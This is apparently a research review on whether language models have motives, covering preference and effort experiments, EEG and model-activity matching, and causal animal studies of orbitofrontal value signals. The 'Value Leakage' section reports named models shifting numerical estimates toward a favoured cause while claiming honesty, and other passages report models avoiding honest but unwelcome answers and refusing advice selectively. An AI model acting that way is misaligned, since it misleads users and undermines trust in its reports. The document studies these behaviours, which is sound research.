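Wang and colleagues argue that training does not easily explain the preference for the short list, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. Pre-training could still explain it, because human writing contains many complaints about dull work and a model could pick the short list because a person would. It is also unclear whether a longer list is any burden to a model.

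In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers had first let models write on any topic, then created questions that would elicit similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all nine categories of questions written by people. But because the leisure questions were designed to elicit texts that models already tended to produce, the preference may show only that a model picks the question whose answer it produces most readily.

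Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such a question rated 310 Elo points lower than an otherwise similar one, so models would choose it over the other about 14% of the time. This is surprising for systems that developers train to be honest, though it would be less surprising in a person.

Nahum and colleagues compared models' choices with their self-reported motivation. Five models rated their motivation for many tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings were fairly stable when the researchers asked again, with an average correlation of 0.88. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks and carried out the one they chose. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher than the other task on average.

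Ratings also predicted how well the models worked, but less strongly. They correlated with overall performance scores at 0.33 to 0.41 and with response length at 0.18 to 0.30. These correlations are hard to interpret because they were measured across different tasks. Models gave low ratings to tasks like counting to a billion, which no model can finish in one answer. A low rating may therefore predict poor work because the task is unsuitable, even if motivation has no effect on effort.

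The researchers also added the same sentence to every task, which avoids this problem. Promising a $1,000 reward or threatening punishment made models more likely to choose a task. Saying that the task was too hard and that there was "no point in trying hard" made them avoid it and do it less well. Rewards did not consistently affect the quality of the work. The researchers paid no money, and the expected response to both messages is obvious from human writing. The discouraging message is also close to an instruction to try less hard.

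### Working harder for a preferred outcome

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* held the task constant and changed only what success would bring. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities to each model's choices about lives saved in different groups and about political policies. These utilities correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices left out of the fit. Each model then wrote for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the prompts.

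| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so preferred outcomes had at most a small effect on average. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger effects, and letting the models reason first on the essay task made no difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not make the models write better than they did when no outcome was at stake. This is evidence against the explanation that the models cared about everyone and so also worked hard for the low-ranked outcomes, which often involved saving lives too.

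Readers of *do llms have desires*, a post about the study by one of its researchers, suggested that the models were already doing their best or could tell that the competition was fake. The reply was that pleas for effort still improved the texts, and that describing a harmful outcome made them worse in the same competition. This second effect also means a stated consequence can affect how well a model writes. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so the worse texts might be a mild form of refusal.

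According to the same post, pleading with models to try harder did not improve their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. If a model always does its best on such tests, studies that measure motivation by accuracy cannot use them to find out what it would work harder for.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examined whether models' preferences predict several kinds of behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They tested five unnamed models on 72 possible donation recipients. Rankings based on the models' pairwise choices closely matched their direct rankings, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

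The models then advised users on where to donate. Their advice followed their preferences almost exactly when they compared two recipients, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, and fairly closely when they divided $100,000 among 36. This is a modest carry-over from preferences to advice, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?" can draw on the same judgement about which organisation does more good. A model could make that judgement and give consistent advice without having a motive of its own.

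All five models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they ranked low. Three models also gave different reasons for refusing, describing the choice as a personal decision in at least 96% of refusals involving the most preferred recipients, compared with 51–61% for the least preferred. Refusing is a different behaviour from ranking, so this is better evidence of carry-over. But low-ranked recipients may be more controversial, and developers often train models to avoid controversy.

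The researchers tested the models' performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. A correct answer would supposedly help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. In one of the first two models, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred to 89.5% for the most preferred.

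Preferences had no detectable effect on longer tasks that required tools, such as searching the web or solving computer security puzzles. These tests could have missed effects as small as those on BoolQ. Each model attempted the security puzzles about 400 times for its five favourite recipients and 400 times for its five least favourite. If half the attempts succeeded, chance would often produce a gap of 3 or 4 percentage points between the two groups. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.6 points would take tens of thousands of attempts for each group.

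Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh any effect of preference on performance. They also raise the possibility that the preferences are shallow associations, strong enough to affect how a model ranks options but too weak to change how it performs. If the first explanation is right, models with less helpfulness training should show larger effects, which could be tested.

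A model can also show different preferences in different kinds of choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to direct questions about their priorities with their play in three social dilemmas, games in which helping others can reduce a player's own payoff. When the models had no assigned persona, their answers suggested more concern for other people and the environment than their play did.

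### Estimates that follow a donation

Stakes sometimes change a model's answers even when the user asks for accuracy. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number, and to a bad cause otherwise. In another version, the good cause got the money if the estimate was below that number.

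Most models gave different estimates in the two versions. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would send money to the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million spots, then moved to 48 million and 41 million, and finally answered 36 million. Its summarised reasoning included repeated statements that it was giving an honest estimate. A Qwen model explicitly planned to give an estimate that would help the good cause.

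The reversal makes this a useful test because a model that had only learned a typical answer to the question about giraffes would give the same estimate in both versions. To shift its estimate in the right direction each time, a model has to connect its answer with the answer's consequences. Word cues are also a poor explanation for the shift, since both versions mention the same causes.

But a model may infer that the user hopes to help the good cause, as the Qwen model did in its reasoning. It could then be acting on what it thinks the user wants. An experimenter could check this by having the user say plainly that they would be happier if the money went to the bad cause.

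How easily a model can affect the outcome also matters. Changing an estimate takes no extra skill and decides where the money goes, while writing a better essay only improves the chance of winning a competition. Good and bad causes also differ more sharply than two groups of people who could be saved. In a small exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Preferences may therefore affect how persistently a model works on a simple task even if they do not improve its writing.

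### Ending a bad conversation

Fitted utilities rank outcomes but do not show which ones a chooser would rather avoid. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) looks for a zero point that separates experiences a model treats as good from those it treats as bad. The paper calls the underlying property functional wellbeing and does not claim that models are conscious. Its several measures of this property agreed more closely in larger models.

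Creative work and kindness raised functional wellbeing, while insults and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules lowered it. When models were given a stop button, they tried to end the bad experiences. The preference carried over to a different behaviour, and pressing the button changed what the model would process next. But a model could also press the button because it is simulating a person's motive for walking away from insults, or because it is following a rule learned when developers trained it to resist being tricked.

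The Center for AI Safety also used optimisation to create "euphorics", inputs that raise functional wellbeing without reducing a model's abilities. Some are text or images, and others are soft prompts, which are numbers fed directly into the network in place of words. Human writing contains little about how anyone reacts to a soft prompt, so a script is a less natural explanation for its effects. However, optimisation tends to raise whatever measure it targets, so a change in behaviour it did not target would be more informative, such as how much dull work a model will do to receive the input again.

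*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) also used a behavioural measure, comparing models' stated preferences with where the models went in a virtual environment. The two generally agreed, but in a second experiment, small changes to the test generally altered the models' responses.

### What a stronger test would need

The studies have different gaps.

| Study | Was the incentive new? | What was at stake for the model? | Did the preference carry over? |
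|---|---|---|---|
| Keeling and colleagues | Familiar incentive in a new game | Only a stated feeling | Not tested |
| Nahum and colleagues | Familiar rewards and threats | Having to do the chosen task | To choice, and less clearly to effort |
| Wang and colleagues | None added | Having to do the chosen task | Not tested |
| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Yes | Only stated effects on others | Not to the quality of writing |
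| Slama and colleagues | Yes, for performance | Only stated effects on others | To advice and refusals, barely to accuracy |
| Betley and colleagues | Yes, and reversible | Only stated effects on others | To estimates |
| Center for AI Safety | A chance to stop | What it would process next | To ending bad experiences |

A stronger test could combine a new incentive with a consequence that really happens. Researchers would first find out which kinds of question a model likes and dislikes answering. They would then give it a dull job, such as converting temperatures, that it could stop at any time. For each batch it completed, the model would actually receive a question to answer. The question would be of a kind it likes in half the sessions and of a kind it dislikes in the other half.

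The required number of conversions would rise from 5 to 10, 20, 40 and so on until the model stopped. If it stopped at 80 for the questions it likes and at 10 for those it dislikes, it would be doing more work for a preferred outcome. Animal researchers similarly keep raising the number of lever presses an animal must make for food. In other sessions, researchers would reverse the rule, so that stopping brought the preferred question and working brought the other. A model that just likes to finish jobs would keep working in both cases.

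The two kinds of question could have made-up names, like the dax and the wug. Researchers could also tell the model that most people prefer the kind it dislikes. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses a related design, in which models read about two invented currencies of equal value, one of which people happen to prefer. It tests whether models adopt the preference and keep it when it lowers their expected earnings. In the test with dull work, a model that copied people's preferences would work harder for the popular questions, even though it had avoided them when it chose for itself.

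Researchers could check whether a motive is simulated by repeating the test with the model writing as other characters, and by asking the model to predict how long a player with different tastes would work.

Some models might never stop, because developers train them to complete whatever a user asks. Researchers could then give such a model a fixed number of words to divide between two equally dull jobs, each earning a different kind of question. Writing more for one job would leave fewer words for the other, so the model could not avoid the choice by working hard at both.

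## Correlations between brain activity and model activity

Researchers can show people and models the same material, record the activity inside both, and measure how closely the recordings match. Although a motive is an internal state, a close match does not by itself show that the two systems share one, because the shared material can make their activity similar even if only one of them cares about it.

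### Two ways to measure a match

Regression predicts one system's activity from the other's. Suppose researchers have k measurements of brain activity, x₁ to xₖ, for each of several film clips, and want to predict a number y that describes a model's activity for the same clip. They look for weights w₁ to wₖ that bring w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ close to y. If there are more measurements than clips, some set of weights will usually fit perfectly by accident. Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalising large weights. It minimises

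Σ(y − w₁x₁ − … − wₖxₖ)² + λΣw²,

where the first sum runs over the clips and a larger λ means a heavier penalty. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and actual values on clips left out of the fit. Researchers can also predict brain activity from a model's activity, as Binz and colleagues did with Centaur and fMRI scans.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares tables of distances between stimuli. A brain and a network have no matching parts to compare directly, but *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) explains that researchers can compare how similar the stimuli are to one another within each system. Suppose a brain measurement is 2 for a clip of a puppy, 1 for a wedding and −3 for a street fight, and a model's activity for the same clips is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.

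| Pair of clips | Distance in the brain | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Puppy and wedding | 1 | 0.2 |
| Puppy and fight | 5 | 0.9 |
| Wedding and fight | 4 | 0.7 |

The distances have the same order in both columns, so their rank correlation is a perfect 1. With three clips this would happen by chance one time in six, but it is far less likely with 28 clips, which give 378 distances. In practice each clip produces a whole pattern of activity, and the distance between two clips is often 1 minus the correlation between their patterns.

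A second viewer might hate puppies and weddings but enjoy fights, with measurements of −2, −1 and 3. The distances are still 1, 5 and 4, so RSA gives the same score for two people with opposite tastes. Regression can miss the difference too, because negative weights reverse the scale.

Similar activity doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks in which one layer turns the input into internal activity and a second turns that activity into an output. If the first layer makes one feature ten times larger and the second shrinks it back, the distances between the network's internal activity patterns change but the output does not. They arranged one network's internal activity into the shape of an elephant while it still gave the right answers. Conversely, two networks with identical internal activity can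 behave differently if their second layers differ. One could approach whatever its first layer represents as pleasant while the other avoids it.

Similarity among the stimuli can also raise the score. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) compared a pair of trained image networks with a pair of networks with random weights. Before adjustment, the trained pair looked no more alike than the random pair. After an adjustment for similarity among the images, the trained pair scored 0.72 and the random pair 0.43. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without a control system.

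### Pleasant and unpleasant film clips

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant something is. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (Radwan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for a common scale of valence in language models and in electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp.

They started with nine very short stories, eight about different emotions and one neutral. The joy story describes an unexpected acceptance letter, and the neutral story describes a queue at the post office. For each story, they ran 50 paraphrases through Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and averaged the model's activity near its last layer. The valence axis is the direction along which the nine averages differ most.

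The EEG data came from 123 people who watched 28 emotional film clips. For each clip, the researchers averaged the recordings over all viewers and reduced them to 160 numbers, one for each of five frequency bands at each of 32 electrodes. They then used ridge regression to predict from these numbers where a written description of the clip would fall on the model's valence axis. For clips left out of the fit, the predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual positions. Radwan and colleagues repeated the regression with other targets.

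| What the regression predicted from the EEG | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Position on Qwen3-4B's valence axis | 0.80 |
| Position on a valence axis from CLIP's text encoder | 0.87 |
| People's ratings of the clips' valence | 0.86 |
| Position on a random direction | 0.07 |

CLIP is a model that learned to match images with captions. Its text encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers and makes no choices, yet its axis had a correlation of 0.87 with the EEG, compared with 0.80 for the language model's axis. That difference could easily be chance, since with 28 clips the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.61 to 0.90. The ratings are an even simpler control, a list of 28 numbers that cannot have a motive, and they reached 0.86.

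The EEG, the language model and the viewers' ratings all contain information about which clips are pleasant. The viewers' average ratings correlated at 0.86 with the EEG and at 0.944 with the language model's axis. If the EEG and the model were related only through those ratings, the expected correlation between them would be about 0.86 × 0.944 = 0.81, almost exactly what the researchers found. This calculation is rough because it combines separately fitted regressions, but it gives no evidence that the brains and the model shared anything beyond the average valence of the clips. Information about valence is also different from motivation, since many people choose to watch films they know will be sad.

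The signal may partly reflect what the clips looked like. The correlation was 0.48 at the best single combination of electrode and frequency band, but it came from nine clips that showed anger, amusement or tenderness. Across the other 19 clips, the correlation was −0.02. The signal was strongest at the back of the head, and Radwan and colleagues attribute it to visual processing of the most arousing clips.

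The correlation also appeared more clearly in the group than in individual viewers. At a fixed set of eight electrodes, the average correlation for single viewers was −0.06. The strongest correlation among each viewer's 160 measurements averaged 0.62, but with so few clips, the strongest among 160 independent measurements of pure noise would be about 0.5.

Radwan and colleagues also tried 25 ways of using the valence axis and similar targets to train networks that recognise emotions from EEG. None reliably improved accuracy, and 16 made it worse. The networks had apparently already learned the useful information about valence from the emotion labels. Radwan and colleagues describe the match with the brain as showing that a direction exists, not as a claim about neuroscience.

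*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) used the same EEG data with a method closer to RSA. Choi and Weber trained classifiers to tell pairs of emotions apart, treated high accuracy as a large distance, and mapped the emotions from these distances. In both the language models and the EEG, neutral lay near the point of a V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Human ratings of emotions also tend to form a V, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant things are usually more arousing than neutral ones. Choi and Weber caution that the similarity "does not constitute evidence of shared cognitive encoding". Their study also does not provide independent confirmation, because its EEG data came from the same 123 viewers.

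### Where models and brains differ

The match is weaker for some kinds of meaning. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. One speaker told eight stories, and 22 people listened to the recordings. Twenty other people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words from the stories on ten qualities. The researchers used the ratings to predict how the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's.

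The models' ratings predicted this about as well as human ratings did, but the ten qualities related to one another and to the brain differently in the models' ratings than in the human ones. The largest differences were for animacy (whether something is alive), emotion and socialness. Larger models were generally closer to people, except for emotion. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn about these qualities through their bodies and relationships, while models learn mainly from text.

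The result for emotion is harder to interpret than it looks. The researchers measured overlap as

overlap = R²(human ratings) / R²(human and model ratings together),

where R² is the share of variation in brain activity that the ratings explain. If human ratings explain 2% and adding a model's ratings raises this to 2.5%, the overlap is 0.8. A low value therefore means that the model's ratings predicted something the human ratings missed. It shows a difference from human ratings, but not necessarily a worse match with the brain.

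The ratings were also of single words without context, while Radwan and colleagues used vivid clips and a model's internal activity. This may help explain why valence matched well in one study and emotion poorly in the other. Neither study required people or models to pursue anything, so neither the strong match nor the weak one is good evidence about whether they share motives.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, raise a more basic objection from research on human emotion. Fear narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. A model could represent the concept of fear without any of these effects. Goldenberg and Gross were responding to the emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude, but the objection also applies to an axis made from nine stories.

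They add that brain activity during the same emotion varies between people and occasions, so a consistent direction for fear looks more like the meaning of the word "fear" than the emotion. This argument is weaker, because a consistent direction can be one part of a pattern that otherwise varies widely.

The point about attention and speed is more useful because researchers can test it. Goldenberg and Gross say that Claude's emotion representations do not narrow its attention, and that each pass through the network has a fixed structure. But a transformer's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier word, depend on its internal activity. A model that reasons in writing can also reason for a shorter or longer time. Researchers could check whether a fear-like state shifts these weights towards threats, shortens the model's reasoning, and persists after the topic changes.

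### Value signals during a choice

Studies of value in the brain usually ask people to choose or bid. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains took part in a snack auction and repeatedly reported what each snack was worth to them. Fast electrical activity at many sites, including some in the orbitofrontal cortex, increased with the value the patient placed on the snack. Other orbitofrontal sites also responded to the value of snacks offered earlier. The value of a snack depended on who was bidding, unlike the average valence of a film clip.

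Even during a choice, activity that looks like a value signal may reflect something else. Suppose a person who doesn't mind risk can choose between $10 for certain and a 50% chance of a larger prize.

| Prize in the gamble | Value of the gamble to this person | Difficulty of choosing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | Low |
| $20 | $10 | High |
| $40 | $20 | Low |

Activity that rises steadily down the table follows the gamble's value, while activity that peaks in the middle follows difficulty. If an experiment included only the first two gambles, researchers could not tell whether activity followed value or difficulty. For someone who strongly dislikes risk, the $40 gamble might be the hardest.

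Zeng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *High-frequency broadband activity in a distributed set of regions encodes subjective value*, used recordings from inside the brain during risky choices to separate activity related to value from activity related to difficulty. Value-related activity lasted longer in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes. Difficulty-related activity was stronger in the anterior insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain, and in the middle temporal gyrus, on the brain's outer surface. All three regions carried both signals, but partly at different recording sites. A model that found the same choices difficult could therefore match some of this brain activity without valuing the same outcomes.

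The timing of brain activity also matters, because activity after a decision could simply reflect the choice or its result. Earlier activity is better evidence of what led to the decision. *Brain Activity Can Predict a Risky Decision Before It's Made* (2026), a news article from the University of California, San Francisco, describes recordings made while people played a video game with risks and rewards. Two neighbouring brain areas competed, and their activity predicted the decision in advance. Activity before a decision can still include preparation to press a button, which probably helped Centaur match activity in the motor cortex.

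### A correlational test of motive

A study could provide evidence about motive by having people and models choose between two tasks, such as a word puzzle and a set of sums, and then do the one they chose. Researchers would compare brain and model activity from before each choice and account for how difficult the choice was.

The study would need some people and models that prefer puzzles and others that prefer sums. Researchers would fit a regression that predicts the value signal of a puzzle-preferring model from the brain activity of people who prefer puzzles. They would then apply the same weights to the brain activity of people who prefer sums. If the brain activity reflects which task is on offer, the regression will still give puzzles a high value in the second group. If the activity reflects what the task is worth to the chooser, the regression should give sums a high value, as a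 model that prefers sums would. RSA would be a poor choice here because people with opposite tastes can have identical tables of distances, as with the two film viewers.

The study would also need a control model without goals. A text encoder like CLIP's could receive the same task descriptions, along with each task's difficulty and average popularity. A stricter control would also receive each person's past choices, which reflect individual tastes. The match would suggest more than shared information only if the choosing model matched the brain better than this control did.

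A more selective measure would help. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) finds the direction in each system's activity that best separates two kinds of image, such as boats and planes. It then compares where each image falls along that direction and ignores the rest of the activity. Two monkeys had a score of 0.57 with each other, while 43 image models averaged 0.29 with the monkeys. Models that classified images more accurately tended to match the monkeys less well. The monkeys only looked at the images, so the researchers inferred these directions without observing any decisions. In the experiment with tasks, researchers could instead use the direction that separates the tasks a chooser takes from those it turns down.

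If the choosing model still matched the brain better than the control, the model might be simulating someone who likes puzzles. The signal might also have no effect on the choice.

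## Changing value signals in the brain

*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* notes that neurons in many brain regions represent the values of offered and chosen goods. Perhaps only some of these signals influence what an animal picks, while the others track value as a speedometer tracks a car's speed, without affecting it.

Some value signals in the brain change with the animal's needs. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) gave monkeys choices between combinations of rewards. As the monkeys tired of some rewards faster than others, their choices shifted, and so did the activity of orbitofrontal neurons. A signal that only reflects what the animal wants, without influencing its choices, would also shift, so researchers have to change the signal and see whether the choices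 change.

Research on vision provided a model for changing value signals. Neurons in the middle temporal area respond to movement in particular directions, and those that respond most to the same direction sit together. Weak electrical stimulation of one cluster biased monkeys' judgements about which way dots were moving. Stronger stimulation also reached clusters tuned to other directions and made the judgements less reliable.

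Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex aren't clustered by the drink they respond to. Those that respond to grape juice are mixed with those that respond to peppermint tea, so an electrode can't stimulate one kind alone. A referee in the *Peer Review File* for a 2020 stimulation study wrote that the ideal experiment would target only the neurons for one option. The researchers had to find another way to favour one juice.

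### Measuring what a drink is worth

In the juice-choice task, a monkey sees two offers displayed as coloured squares on a screen. The colour indicates the kind of juice and the number of squares indicates the amount. The monkey chooses by moving its eyes to one of two targets and then receives the juice.

Researchers call the preferred juice A and the other B. A monkey offered one drop of each usually takes A, but it will take B if offered enough of it. The relative value, ρ, is the number of drops of B that the monkey finds as attractive as one drop of A.

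Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) adapted the task for mice in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*. The mice chose between sugar water (A) and plain water (B), with smells in place of squares. The researchers estimated ρ with a version of the logit rule:

P(B) = 1/(1 + exp(−η[ln(q_B/q_A) − ln ρ])).

Here q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer, and η measures how sharply choices change as the amounts change. In one session, ρ was 2.2 and η was 2.1. According to the formula, when offered one drop of sugar water, that mouse would choose plain water instead 16% of the time if the alternative was one drop, 45% if it was two, and 78% if it was four.

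Because the amounts vary, two drinks are enough to distinguish a change in value, which moves ρ, from distraction, which lowers η.

Recordings from monkeys performing the task showed three groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. Offer value cells follow the value of one juice on offer, chosen juice cells indicate which juice the monkey picks, and chosen value cells follow the value of the juice it picks. The table shows what each group would represent for a monkey that values one drop of grape juice as much as two drops of tea. Values are in drops of tea.

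| Cell group | 1 grape or 1 tea (monkey picks grape) | 1 grape or 4 tea (monkey picks tea) |
|---|---|---|
| Offer value, grape | 2 | 2 |
| Offer value, tea | 1 | 4 |
| Chosen juice | Grape | Tea |
| Chosen value | 2 | 4 |

A decision needs the offer values as inputs, whereas the chosen juice and its value are available only once the monkey has decided.

### Raising the value of an offer

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, used range adaptation to get around the mixing of neurons. Offer value cells adapt to the range of values available in a session. If the offers of tea run from 0 to 4 drops, the tea cells spread their full range of firing rates over those 4 drops. If the offers run from 0 to 10 drops, the same firing rates cover all 10, so a given increase in firing represents a larger increase in tea.

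An electrode that raises firing equally in both groups should therefore add more value to the juice with the wider range. If R_A and R_B are the two ranges, measured in drops of B, and f is the increase in firing as a fraction of the cells' full range, the predicted change in relative value is

Δρ = f(R_A − R_B).

Suppose stimulation raises firing by 5% of its range, and the value of grape juice spans a range equal to 10 drops of tea, while the value of tea spans 4 drops. Grape juice then gains 0.5 drops of value and tea gains 0.2, so ρ rises by 0.3, say from 2 to 2.3. If the ranges are swapped, ρ falls by 0.3 instead.

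The researchers tested this prediction in 97 sessions with two monkeys. In about half of the trials, they applied a current of 50 microamps while both offers were on the screen. Choices tended to shift towards the juice with the wider range. The size of the shift correlated with the difference in ranges at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so differences in range accounted for about 28% and 8% of the variation between sessions. These effects are modest, but the prediction was unusually specific. If the current had simply confused the monkeys or pulled their eyes to one side, it would not obviously have shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range.

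The researchers ran 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions, keeping the juices and the electrode's position the same and changing only the ranges. The bias usually moved in the predicted direction, and neither the juices nor the electrode's position could explain that shift.

The effect remained in 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often. This suggests that it did not come from confused monkeys falling back on the juice they had chosen most often that day, which tended to be the one with the wider range. Stimulation also made the monkeys respond faster, as they normally do when the juice they choose is worth more to them, and it did not make them abandon more trials.

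### Disrupting the comparison

In another experiment, the offers appeared one after the other, and the researchers applied stronger currents, usually 125 microamps, during one of them. Stimulation during either offer biased choices towards the other. The current seemed to interfere with the valuation of the juice on the screen. This may be because the neurons for that juice were already firing fast, so the current added less to its value than to the value of the absent juice.

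Strong stimulation also made choices noisier, but only when applied during the second offer. A monkey can value the first offer as soon as it appears, but cannot compare the two until it has seen both. The extra noise therefore suggested that the current had disrupted the comparison. Such a strong current may also have spread to nearby nerve fibres and affected other regions.

In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) kept the current from spreading far by using only 5 to 15 microamps. They stimulated two monkeys during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. Again, choices became noisier only when they stimulated during the second offer.

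| Current (microamps) | Bias towards the juice with the wider range | Bias against the juice on the screen | Noisier choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | No | No clear effect | Yes, during the second offer |
| 25 | Weak | No | No |
| 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 or more | No | Yes | Yes, during the second offer |

Noisier choices can come from blurred values, a poor comparison or trouble carrying out the choice. If blurred values were the cause, choices should have been affected during the first offer too. Trouble carrying out the choice is unlikely because this part of the monkey brain does not represent movements, and response times did not change. The monkeys also made no more errors than usual, which counts against a loss of interest in the task.

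Oddly, the noise disappeared at 25 and 50 microamps and returned at 125. The researchers suggest that very weak currents mainly activate inhibitory neurons and so upset the balance that the comparison depends on. This explanation is speculative, and it is hard to know what the weakest currents did without recordings of those neurons during stimulation.

### Silencing the area

Stimulation can show that a signal influences choice, but not whether the animal needs the signal to choose. Kuwabara and colleagues tested whether mice need it using optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein. In seven mice, they used blue light to activate inhibitory neurons in the lateral orbital area, the counterpart of the region stimulated in monkeys. These neurons silenced nearby neurons.

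Choices became noisier in all seven mice, and relative values changed erratically from session to session. Five of the seven developed stronger preferences for one side, and five were more influenced by which drink they had just chosen. Without the area's normal activity, the mice apparently relied on simple habits. Shining the same light into the brains of three mice without the protein had no clear effect.

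The mice also licked about 8% less often, but the sessions with the largest drop in licking were not the ones with the worst choices. An effect on smell is harder to rule out, since the mice learned about the offers by smelling them. The light-sensitive protein had also spread into neighbouring areas. A statistical analysis attributed the impairment to the lateral orbital area, but it used only five mice to distinguish between 12 areas.

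*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, by Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), compared four brain areas in rats by silencing them. Earlier studies had found value signals in all four. The researchers also silenced two connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, one to the thalamus and one to the dorsomedial striatum. In the task, images on a screen showed the rats how much blackcurrant or lemon water they could have on each side.

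| What the researchers silenced | Rats chose the larger reward | Flavour preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Less often | Disrupted |
| Dorsomedial striatum | Less often | Unchanged |
| Connection from orbitofrontal cortex to striatum | Less often | Unchanged |
| Prelimbic cortex | As usual | Unchanged |
| Mediodorsal thalamus | As usual | Unchanged |

The last two rows illustrate why correlation was not enough. Both areas carry value signals, yet the rats chose normally without them. With only six or seven rats per area, though, the study could have missed small effects.

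Gore and colleagues also gave the rats a version of the task with no choice, in which a single image signaled a single reward. Rats normally respond faster when they expect a larger drink, and they still did so when the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex or the striatum. Silencing either area impaired the rats only when they had to choose, which suggests that they could still see the image, remember what it was worth and move.

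Recordings suggested that information about the choice passed from the orbitofrontal cortex to the striatum. The choice appeared in orbitofrontal activity about 24 milliseconds earlier than in striatal activity when rats chose the larger reward, but about 45 milliseconds later when they chose the smaller one. The 24-millisecond lead is barely larger than its standard error of 23 milliseconds, so the difference in timing between the two kinds of choice is firmer evidence than the lead.

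### Rats that chose as before

Other experiments in rats found no effect on choice. In *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017) silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex while rats chose between food pellets of different flavours, and the rats chose as usual. But the same inactivation stopped the rats from adjusting their responses to a cue after the researchers devalued the food it predicted.

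The group then inactivated the medial orbitofrontal cortex, where human brain scans often show value signals and where damage can alter people's decisions (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*). Six rats chose between two flavours in 50 pairs of sessions, one with light reaching the brain and one with the light blocked. With light reaching the brain, the average indifference point was 1.65 pellets whether the laser was on or off. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.56 to 1.74, so the study would have detected a change of about a tenth. Choices were no noisier and stayed consistent across three foods.

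The inactivation did affect behaviour in a different task, in which four of the rats pressed a lever for pellets while the number of presses required kept rising. They gave up sooner when the area was inactivated, but they pressed at their normal speed until then, and they ate as much as usual from a bowl. The medial area therefore seemed to affect how hard the rats would work for food, but not which food they preferred.

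The 2017 result directly contradicts the mouse study, but the medial result does not, because the mouse study silenced the lateral area. Kuwabara and colleagues suspect that the inactivation in the 2017 study was too weak. That study used a protein that often silences neurons less completely, and the genes for such proteins spread less reliably in rats than in mice. The rats also did the choice task before the devaluation task, so the protein had more time to build up before the test that showed an effect. This explanation is plausible, but it requires the inactivation to have been strong enough to affect one task and too weak to affect the other.

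Gardner and colleagues favour the explanation that several circuits can support a choice. If so, raising the signal in one circuit could change the decision, while silencing it would leave other circuits able to support the choice. This would explain why stimulation changed monkeys' choices but silencing left rats' choices normal.

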